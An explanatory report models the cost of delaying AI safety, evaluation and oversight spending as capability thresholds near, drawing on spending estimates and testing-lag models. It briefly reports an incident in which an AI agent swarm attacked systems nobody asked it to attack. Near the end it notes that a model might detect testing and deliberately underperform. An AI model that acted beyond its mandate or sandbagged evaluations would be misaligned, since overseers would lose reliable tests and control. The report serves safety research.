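# The cost of delaying AI safety and oversight investment as capability thresholds approach

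## What is being delayed, and why delay can be costly

Safety investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money, staff or computing power that companies, governments and private funders put into evaluation, oversight, security and safety research, or into the institutions that run them. Nearly all of it takes time to provide protection. A testing team has to hire people and negotiate access to models, and a research programme can run for years before it produces a method that engineers can use. Meanwhile, AI systems improve and may reach a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a specified serious harm becomes possible unless safeguards are in place. The cost of delay is the expected value that an actor loses by starting an investment later, minus the value of what the actor saves or learns by waiting. This cost can be very large, but it can also be negative, in which case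 waiting is the better choice.

### What safety investment buys

The most familiar item being delayed is the test for dangerous abilities, which people in the field call an evaluation. Staff check whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network unaided or give real help to someone designing a pathogen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone is selling it. So the tests have to come before release, and the testers need both trusted access to unreleased systems and the skill to examine them.

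Oversight means people and software that monitor models as they run and can stop them. Security keeps outsiders from stealing or tampering with a model, and keeps the model inside the systems its operators gave it. Safety research is the search for better methods. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the term for testing, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and alignment (the effort to give a model the aims its makers want).

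A safety finding protects people only if some institution has the authority and staff to act on it, and the arrangements for this are new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it is giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access like that of employees. But such access still depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls society's resilience the most neglected defence.

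A company can expand its safety work quickly once it decides to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after an incident in July, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But workweeks measure the effort put in, and they are a poor guide to when protections will be in place.

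### Delaying safety and delaying AI

Postponing safety investment is different from postponing AI itself, though people often confuse the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, distinguishes between them. He argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow capability growth to give prevention time to keep up.

Whether more safety work delays AI depends on where the computing power for it comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that splits its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In this model, extra safety work delays AI if it takes computing power from capability research, but if it takes that power from customers, every capability arrives on the same date as before.

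Delaying AI does not always make anyone safer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists one kind of pause in which a company stops improving its models and uses all its computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model of that pause, safety research stops too.

Slowing AI development carries risk even when the extra time is used well. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months at each level, and every month with a dangerous model in use carries some risk. The extra time therefore helps only as far as safety research makes use of it. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. From here on, "delay" on its own means delay of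 safety investment, and slowing AI is relevant where it changes the consequences of that delay.

### A worked example: the smoke alarm

A homeowner is deciding whether to order a $30 smoke alarm today or a year from now. Say that a serious fire has a chance of half a percent a year, and that a working alarm would reduce the expected damage and injury from a fire by $40,000. (The figures are invented.)

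The half percent is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Delivery and fitting take a month, which is the lead time between starting a safety investment and having protection that works. An order today protects the house from the end of month 1, and an order in a year protects it from the end of month 13. Waiting a year adds twelve unprotected months and an expected loss of 0.005 × $40,000 = $200.

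Delay also has a benefit, because the owner keeps the $30 for a year. Discounting, which gives money less weight the later it is paid or received, puts a value on that benefit. At 5 percent a year, $30 paid next year is equivalent to $28.57 paid today, a saving of $1.43. If alarms also become $10 better or cheaper over the year, the net cost of delay is about $189.

Multiplying the hazard rate by the time, as above, approximates the probability only while the result is small. Gan gives the general rule, which is that the probability equals 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

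A house can catch fire in any month, but the harm attached to a capability threshold becomes possible only once AI reaches it, on a date nobody knows. To make the house example match, suppose the house is at no risk until a fireworks workshop opens next door, and that an alarm starts working a month after it is ordered. For AI, a timeline distribution is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a capability threshold. The equivalent for the house is the owner's beliefs about when the workshop will open. If the workshop certainly cannot open for three years, ordering the alarm in a year protects the house as well as ordering it now. If the workshop opens between month 1 and month 13, waiting a year leaves the house exposed when ordering now would have protected it. If it opens tomorrow, even an alarm ordered today leaves the house exposed for the first month.

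Preparedness is how much protection would be in place if the threshold arrived today. An alarm still in its box adds nothing to it.

A step is irreversible if it cannot be undone, or if undoing it costs far more than avoiding it. In the example, a fatal fire is irreversible, but buying an alarm is not, as long as the shop takes returns. The receipt then has option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The value of information is how much better one can expect to decide with a piece of information than without it. Suppose a consumer magazine will publish tests of smoke alarms next month, and the owner expects them to improve the choice by $5. A month without an alarm costs about $17, so waiting for the tests is a mistake. The owner can also buy an alarm today and exchange it if the tests favor another one.

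### The parts of a delay cost

The cost of delay is the value of starting now minus the value of starting later. This difference has five parts.

| Part | Effect on the cost of delay | Smoke alarm | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater chance of being unprepared | Raises it | Fire breaks out before the alarm works | AI reaches the threshold before the safeguards work |
| Hurrying | Raises it | Paying extra for same-day fitting | Bidding for scarce staff, cutting tests short |
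| Lost compounding | Raises it | Hardly any | Fewer trained people and less knowledge at each later date |
| Money saved | Lowers it | A year's interest on $30 | Funds and computing power free for other uses |
| Lessons learned | Lowers it | Better alarms, published tests | Stronger models to study, a clearer view of the threat |

A company that starts late can pay to shorten the lead time, for instance by hiring experts away from other organizations, and to the extent this works, it reduces the risk of being unprepared. An estimate therefore counts the same delay twice if it adds the full cost of rushing to the full risk the company would have faced without rushing.

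Compounding may matter a good deal in research. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance. Hundreds of people now work in it. If a field doubles in size every two years, starting it two years late leaves it half as large as it would have been at every later date until growth levels off. Knowledge can build up in a similar way. Gan treats it as a stock, so what researchers learn now keeps lowering the danger from every later model, provided the lessons carry over.

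His illustrative scenario shows how little time there may be to spare. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, it takes about 17 months to bring the danger from the final model under a limit of roughly 1 percent a month. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months. These numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

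The benefits of delay should be counted as carefully as its harms. Sarma and colleagues note that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and that premature rules can burden small firms more than large ones and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so they are easy to underrate beside a vivid catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the appeal to catastrophe, taken to extremes, would justify almost any level of spending.

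Amodei compares alignment work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that is right, some early safety spending would have taught researchers little. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, but adds that waiting leaves the earlier dangers unaddressed.

### How close a threshold might be

As of December 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work on their own, do part of the research at the companies that build them. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, with humans still central to the work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that models at Anthropic have been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that METR attributes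 most of the acceleration to AI itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are improving quickly too.

People who think a threshold is near worry that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, and that capabilities could then advance faster than safety work, which still moves at the old pace. In September, Amodei estimated that in 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could take over the internet using a network of hijacked computers. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. Mother Jones calls the shortest of these timelines an outlier, because most people who fear such extreme risks expect them in a few years, not a few months.

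Others doubt that the tests measure what matters. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. They report that leading agents wrote research papers for them, which expert reviewers rejected. They also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than capability does. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply.

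The two camps rely partly on evidence from different companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. But the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can inspect only some of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

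A person can side with the doubters and still think delay is harmful. If institutions change slowly, safeguards that depend on them have long lead times and suffer most from a late start. Disagreement among experts also does not justify planning around the most comfortable date. Ord compares a planner who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

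### Four answers to the question of when

Sarma and colleagues favour making a core set of investments now, including in technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They consider these investments worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The risk of investing now is that some of the money goes to protection against the wrong threats.

A planner who waits for evidence can target safety work better. OpenAI, for example, increased its safety work after July in response to a warning that, by Amodei's account, involved no injuries and little economic damage. But waiting fails if the time between the first clear warning and the harm is shorter than the time needed to prepare. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us.

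An actor can commit now to act later by choosing a trigger, an observable result that, once seen, obliges the actor to put agreed safeguards in place. This is difficult because somebody has to rule on whether the result has occurred. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

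The remaining answer is to leave much of the work to more capable AI, which might do it faster and for less money. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance alignment as well as capabilities by March 2028. Such a system can replace investment today only if it arrives early enough for its work to be turned into effective protection before the threshold is reached, and if people can check that work.

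## How to calculate the expected cost of a delay

If a safety investment gives no protection until it is finished and full protection from then on, delaying its start by d years changes the outcome only if the threshold arrives between the two possible completion dates. With a lead time of L years, those dates are year L and year L + d.

Write F(t) for the probability that AI has reached the threshold by year t, and Δq for the amount by which working protection lowers the chance of catastrophe when the threshold arrives. Then:

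Added risk = Δq × [F(L + d) − F(L)]

Suppose that crossing the threshold unprepared leads to catastrophe 10 percent of the time, and crossing it prepared does so 4 percent of the time, so Δq is 6 percentage points. If the threshold has a 12 percent chance of arriving in the gap, the delay adds 0.12 × 6, or about 0.7 of a percentage point, to the risk of catastrophe.

### Why the cost rises and then falls

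The simplest timeline distribution has a constant hazard rate, λ, which equals 1 divided by the average number of years until arrival. In that case F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt). With a lead time of two years and a delay of one, the results are:

| Average time until arrival | Chance that AI arrives before protection, starting now | The same, starting in a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | 14% | 4% |
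| 10 years | 18% | 26% | 8% |
| 5 years | 33% | 45% | 12% |
| 2.5 years | 55% | 70% | 15% |
| 1 year | 86% | 95% | 9% |
| 6 months | 98% | almost 100% | 2% |

When the threshold is far off, it will most likely arrive after year 3, and an actor who waits a year will probably still be ready in time. When the threshold is nearer, it is more likely to arrive between years 2 and 3, where the delay matters. When it is nearer still, it will most likely arrive before year 2, when even an immediate start would be too late. The probability that the delay matters is highest when the average arrival time is d ÷ ln((L + d)/L) years, which is 2.47 here, or roughly the lead time (L) plus half the delay (d).

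The 2 percent in the last row is low because the actor is almost certain to be caught unprepared whatever happens next, and most of the damage was done by not starting years ago. It also applies only to work that takes two years. When the threshold is one year away on average, the bracket is 38 percent for a safeguard that takes six months, compared with 9 percent for one that takes two years. So as a threshold approaches, slow projects become less urgent and quick ones more urgent. The evidence on how long real safeguards take comes later.

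The rows describe different beliefs about when the threshold will arrive, and waiting does not by itself move an actor down them. Under a constant hazard rate, the expected wait is the same after a year without the threshold as it was before. Under other distributions, it changes as time passes. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to arrive at any time between three and seven years from now. Delaying a two-year project by one year then adds no risk, because the project still finishes in time. After that year, delaying by another year adds a 25 percent chance that the threshold arrives before the project finishes.

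### When half-finished protection counts

Few safety programmes work like a switch. A company can put monitoring on its riskiest systems first, and a testing team with half its planned staff can still run some tests. Suppose, then, that protection builds up evenly over the two years, so that a programme one year old delivers half of Δq. This is the same as splitting the programme into many small projects, with lead times spread evenly between zero and two years. The bracket becomes the average over all those lead times:

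(1 − e^(−λd)) × (1 − e^(−λL)) ÷ (λL)

| Average time until arrival | All or nothing | Protection builds evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4% | 5% |
| 10 years | 8% | 9% |
| 5 years | 12% | 15% |
| 2.5 years | 15% | 23% |
| 1 year | 9% | 27% |
| 6 months | 2% | 21% |

The change reverses the advice for near thresholds but hardly matters for distant ones. The expected cost now peaks when the threshold is about 14 months away, rather than two and a half years, and the peak nearly doubles, to 28 percent. When the threshold is six months away, the expected cost of a one-year delay is about thirteen times what the all-or-nothing model implies. The expected cost still falls when the threshold is very close, because a programme that starts a few weeks beforehand will have achieved little by then.

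The right version of the calculation depends on the work. If the last step of a programme is to give somebody the authority to act on test results, the programme provides most of its benefit only once that step is complete.

Both versions assume that all the danger comes at the moment of arrival. But a dangerous model may stay in use for years, with some chance of catastrophe each year. In that case, F should describe the date of the catastrophe rather than the date of the threshold. Suppose AI crossed the threshold this morning, the hazard of catastrophe is now 10 percent a year, and protection will end the danger once it works. A one-year delay then adds 8 percentage points of risk, the same as for an event ten years away on average. An actor who has missed the threshold may therefore still be able to prevent the harm.

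Gan similarly values a month of safety learning as the knowledge gained that month multiplied by the hazard still ahead. In his 75 percent scenario, the cumulative hazard at the outset is 1.39. If a month's learning cut later hazard by 5 percent (an invented figure), losing that month at the start would add about 0.07 to the cumulative hazard and raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 77 percent. Losing it when only a tenth of the hazard remained would add a tenth as much hazard. In this kind of model, safety work loses value as the remaining hazard shrinks, but there is no date on which its value drops to zero.

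### From risk to money

The added risk and the savings from waiting have to be in the same unit to be compared. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, borrows the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution, which values a statistical life at about $10 million. This means that people, taken together, will pay about that much to remove many small risks that add up to one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head.

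For example, a programme might cost $10 billion and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. If the threshold is five years away on average and the all-or-nothing bracket is 12 percent, a year's delay costs about $1,200 per person, or $400 billion across 330 million Americans. Waiting saves about half a billion dollars in interest, but starting now would be far better even if waiting saved the whole $10 billion. This result depends almost entirely on Δq. If the programme lowered the risk by a thousandth as much, the delay would cost about $0.4 billion, and the programme would not be worth its price in any year.

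Jones himself asks how much to spend, and leaves aside when to begin. In his model a person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or does not, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The best plan is to spend until the last dollar of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the risk it removes. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers:

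s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for v, the product ηδv is 1.8 percent.

For the full model, Jones assumes that spending has diminishing returns and that no amount of money can remove some of the risk. His inputs are:

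| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk materialises | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the model's baseline case, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It is 16.9 percent with five years left and 10.2 percent with twenty, because spending over more years makes up for spending less in each.

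Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. It was zero in a third of runs, generally because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These figures don't count future generations. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the average to 18.4 percent.

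These shares look too high, even by Jones's own valuations. Spending at 15.8 percent for ten years costs each person about $88,000, with annual consumption at his figure of $56,000. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the equation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount to spend at the baseline inputs would be zero, and the simulated shares would shrink too.

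The three-number estimate still supports spending, but less of it. Spread over ten years, 1.8 percent of GDP becomes 0.18 percent a year, or about $56 billion. Jones recommends 1 percent, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. Over a decade that comes to about $8,600 per person, which pays for itself if it cuts the risk of death by 0.086 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would achieve less than half of that reduction. But nobody has experience of spending a whole year's GDP on AI safety, and the first few billion dollars could easily do more good per dollar than that baseline implies. In slides from August 2025, Jones made the more modest claim that a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion, was straightforward to justify.

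### What is spent now

Actual spending is far below all of these figures. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table of grantmakers, add up to about $550 million given in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of the entries are guesses, and the table counts some money twice because one funder passes it to another. Even so, funding has grown. DT Next's *Future-proofing* reports an estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide in 2024, made by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who went through grant databases.

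Company spending is harder to estimate. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It has said that safety took 6 percent of its research and development computing power in a sample week in July 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives its total computing and infrastructure bill as $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. If all of that had gone to research, safety's 6 percent would be about $540 million. The true computing figure is lower because some of the spending went to serving paying customers, as much as 27 to 38 percent by Gan's reading of the accounts. The estimate also leaves out salaries, and the sample week may not be typical.

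Published research cannot replace financial accounts as a measure of what a company spends on safety. For *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke had a language model sort the titles of 378 posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety share appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters objected that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

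Philanthropy's $1.8 billion plus a generous estimate of $1.1 billion a year for Anthropic's safety computing comes to less than 1 percent of Jones's $310 billion, and about a twentieth of the reduced estimate of $56 billion. Including other companies, governments and salaries would raise the total, but it would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach Jones's figure.

Spending on AI itself shows that sums of this size are possible. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts US AI investment at $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Some people have proposed basing safety spending on AI budgets instead of GDP. Gan cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power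 it had then secured to aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's 6 percent in July is well below both.

### Objections to the estimates

The obvious objection is that the probabilities are made up. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones for taking on the question but doubts the surveys of AI researchers behind the risk figures. He notes that respondents can be overconfident, swayed by wording, and too influenced by vivid dangers that come to mind easily. He also quotes critics who think the survey's questions presuppose the worry they are meant to measure. He finds the comparison with Covid-19 loose because its deaths and costs were concrete when the US gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a 0.3 percent risk of death. Climate change may be a closer parallel, with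 better-understood probabilities, and he puts US spending on it at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the probabilities need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and don't appeal to the welfare of distant generations. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

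Shulman and Thornley then make the test harder by assuming that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year roughly halves the value of that benefit, to $646 billion, but the package still passes. If the package instead reduces the risk by half a percentage point, which they think is more realistic, and the assumptions about prices and discounting are less severe, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

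The support for the tenth of a point is thin, though. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that all fit the present evidence, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their case is firmer for pandemics, because Covid-19 was costly enough to justify the pandemic measures without any forecast of something worse. AI has no such record, but it accounts for only a small part of the package, at most $10 billion. On their harsher assumptions, that $10 billion pays for itself if it prevents a catastrophe in one world out of about 65,000. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance would need only a small fraction of that risk to be preventable, but the calculation gives no evidence that any particular programme would prevent that much.

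Effectiveness is the weaker input in all these estimates. In slides, Lashkari puts question marks over Jones's assumption about how much risk a dollar removes. More money may not help much if there are too few good projects and people to spend it on. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, raises this worry about the large fortunes that may soon flow into the field. Some of the money could even do harm because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable. If that research brings the threshold forward, F changes along with Δq, and the basic formula overstates the value of starting early.

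Jones partly answers this by letting effectiveness range from almost zero to complete success, and the runs with no spending show what happens if money does little. But a uniform range is itself a guess. An actor who knows little about the odds might instead choose, as Lashkari suggests, the plan whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. This rule favours spending more only if the spending also helps in the worst case. If the worst case includes a danger that money cannot reduce, the rule favours keeping the money.

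Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because most of the measures researchers propose would affect both. He points out that Jones's planner decides once, while real governments and companies learn about the danger as they go. The basic delay formula also leaves out what an actor learns by waiting.

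## How late testing hides an approaching threshold

An actor who delays investing learns that a threshold is approaching only if somebody is testing for it. Tests take time to build, so postponing them also delays the information needed to time other safety and oversight investments.

### What counts as a threshold

To define a capability threshold precisely, a company or legislature has to specify what the AI system can do, who would use it, what those people could already do without it, and which safeguards are missing. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework specified most of these for biology. It set its "High" threshold at the point where a model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

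Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

Laws tend to rely on quantities that regulators can count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage from one incident, but it applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can calculate these totals in advance, without testing the model, but they are only a rough guide to what the model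 can do. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so counting operations would not have revealed it.

### Lines drawn across slopes

Research speed-ups of 1.9 and 2.1 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but they are about equally worrying, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two. METR got 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Rodriguez. The published estimate from benchmark scores, which Zvi quotes, is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Toby Ord thinks the same scores could mean a speed-up of only 1.4, because one of the models came from a much larger training run. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. Rodriguez adds that the company has not said what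 it will do in response, only that it is evaluating the implications.

For other harms, the threshold may be sharper. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that for some achievements, such as a scientific breakthrough, any success is transformative and a better success rate adds little. Designing a dangerous pathogen could be similar. A model that goes from never succeeding to succeeding once in a hundred attempts barely raises its test score. But a person who can make a thousand attempts, and can tell which ones worked, now has about ten successes.

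The harm from finding out late depends on how the hazard grows after the threshold is crossed. If it jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, doubling the lag in detection doubles the cumulative hazard, but if it climbs steadily from zero, doubling the lag quadruples it. When the hazard climbs steadily, a short lag therefore does little harm, but the harm grows quickly as the lag gets longer.

### What a late test delays

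Suppose a company waits until tests show that a threshold is near before it strengthens its security, hires monitoring staff and restricts access to its models. Each of these takes a year. If the tests come six months late, all three safeguards can be six months late. Those six months count toward d in the delay formula for every project that waits for the results, so late testing can do several times as much damage as postponing any one safeguard. Projects that don't wait for the results aren't delayed, and a company can limit the damage by acting on results well short of the threshold. Late testing can also waste money, because an actor with no results may pay for protection against a danger that is still years away.

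Even an evaluator with inside access needs time to see a change. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They published their findings in November 2026, about a year after the speed-up there seems to have begun. Results from unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

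### A model of testing

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how far test results lag behind an AI system's true level of danger. It puts all dangers on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples, and arranges tests along it by severity. Nobody observes the system's true level directly. Tests above that level never detect danger, and tests below it may miss danger because they are imperfect. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger, so it can fall below the true level but never exceed it.

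How far short it falls depends on the detection rate, written r, which describes how good the tests are at each level. An evaluator misses the crossing of a threshold y* if every test between y* and the system's true level y fails to detect anything. With a constant detection rate, the chance of having noticed the crossing is:

1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

This is the rule that converts a cumulative hazard into a probability, with levels of danger in place of months. With a rate r of 2, the evaluator has an 86 percent chance of noticing by the time the system is one level past the threshold. With a rate of 0.5, the chance is 39 percent. The average gap between the true level and the estimate settles at 1/r, which is half a level in the first case and two levels in the second.

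Bova and colleagues then vary where they place the tests. The table uses a threshold at level 5 and gives the chance that the evaluator still hasn't noticed the crossing when AI reaches level 10. The lag is the average number of levels past the threshold at which the evaluator notices, excluding cases where it never does. "Thorough" means a detection rate of 2, "sparse" means 0.5, and "few" means 0.1.

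| Where the tests are | Thorough: chance of missing | Thorough: lag | Sparse: chance of missing | Sparse: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly along the scale | Almost 0% | 0.5 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Mostly below level 6, few above | 9% | 0.5 | 41% | 1.3 |
| Mostly above level 6, few below | Almost 0% | 1.4 | 12% | 2.2 |

In the sparse case, cutting the tests above level 6 means that many dangers that would have been detected late are not detected at all. Those dangers no longer count towards the measured lag, which falls from 1.6 levels to 1.3. An evaluator who judges a testing programme by how promptly it detected the dangers it caught can therefore mistake a worse programme for a better one.

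In the bottom row, thorough testing detects nearly every crossing, but with little warning. When the true level reaches 5, the average estimate is only about 1. Anyone relying on that estimate would think the threshold was far away until AI came within range of the harder tests and the estimate jumped.

Faster AI progress makes the problem worse. Suppose a team can build a fixed number of tests a month, and AI starts moving up the capability scale twice as fast. The team now has half as many tests for each level, so the detection rate halves and, on average, AI is twice as far past the threshold when the team finds out. The lag in months stays the same.

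### Where to put the tests

Bova and colleagues advise an evaluator with a fixed budget to split it between tests for severe dangers and tests near the estimated level of today's best systems. Testing only near that level fails because each round of tests depends on the last estimate, so if one estimate is too low, the next tests are aimed too low as well, and the errors build up. An evaluator who tests only around a distant threshold sees no trend leading up to it, and may take that as a reason to spend less on testing. There may also be harms below the threshold if it was set too high.

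By the same reasoning, a late start is hard to make up. A team that begins late has to build the same tests in less time, without earlier results to guide it. Starting early is not enough if funding then declines. In one simulation, competition between companies steadily reduces the money for new tests. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, which could persuade people that they understand the danger. Near the threshold, AI advances beyond what those tests can measure, and the estimate falls far behind.

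The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. The model excludes false alarms, which real tests can raise. It also treats each test as an independent chance to find the danger, which is too optimistic if an AI system recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The system might do the same on every similar test, so adding more of them would hardly help, even though each one raises the chance of detection in the formula.

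### When money for tests is short

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds costs and a budget. In METR's data on tasks that human professionals have also done, he finds that when a task takes a person twice as long, running an AI system on it costs about twice as much. A full evaluation in his simulation covers tasks ranging from those the system solves 90 percent of the time to those it solves 10 percent of the time. When money is short, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. Because cost rises in proportion to task length, a team with a tenth of the money has to drop roughly every task more than a tenth as long as the longest one in the full evaluation.

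Dropping hard tasks from a test can weaken a threshold without anyone changing its wording. Suppose a company says it will act when a model solves 60 percent of a set of tasks. If the company drops the hardest tasks to save money, 60 percent no longer represents the ability it was worried about. Bova corrects for this by giving harder tasks more weight in the score. But then a model that has crossed the threshold may score too low, because the tasks that would have raised its score are gone. In his simulations, which run from 2025 to 2030, weighted scores show the crossing on time only when the budget is close to full. As the budget shrinks, they show it late, and more and more often they never show it.

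Bova finds that METR's own method works much better. The method fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The curve can extend past the longest task in the test, so losing the hardest tasks matters less. However, the simulated models follow exactly the type of curve the method assumes, an advantage it may not have with real models. The simulation also assumes that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every seven months, about half the pace METR now reports.

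### What a time horizon shows

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

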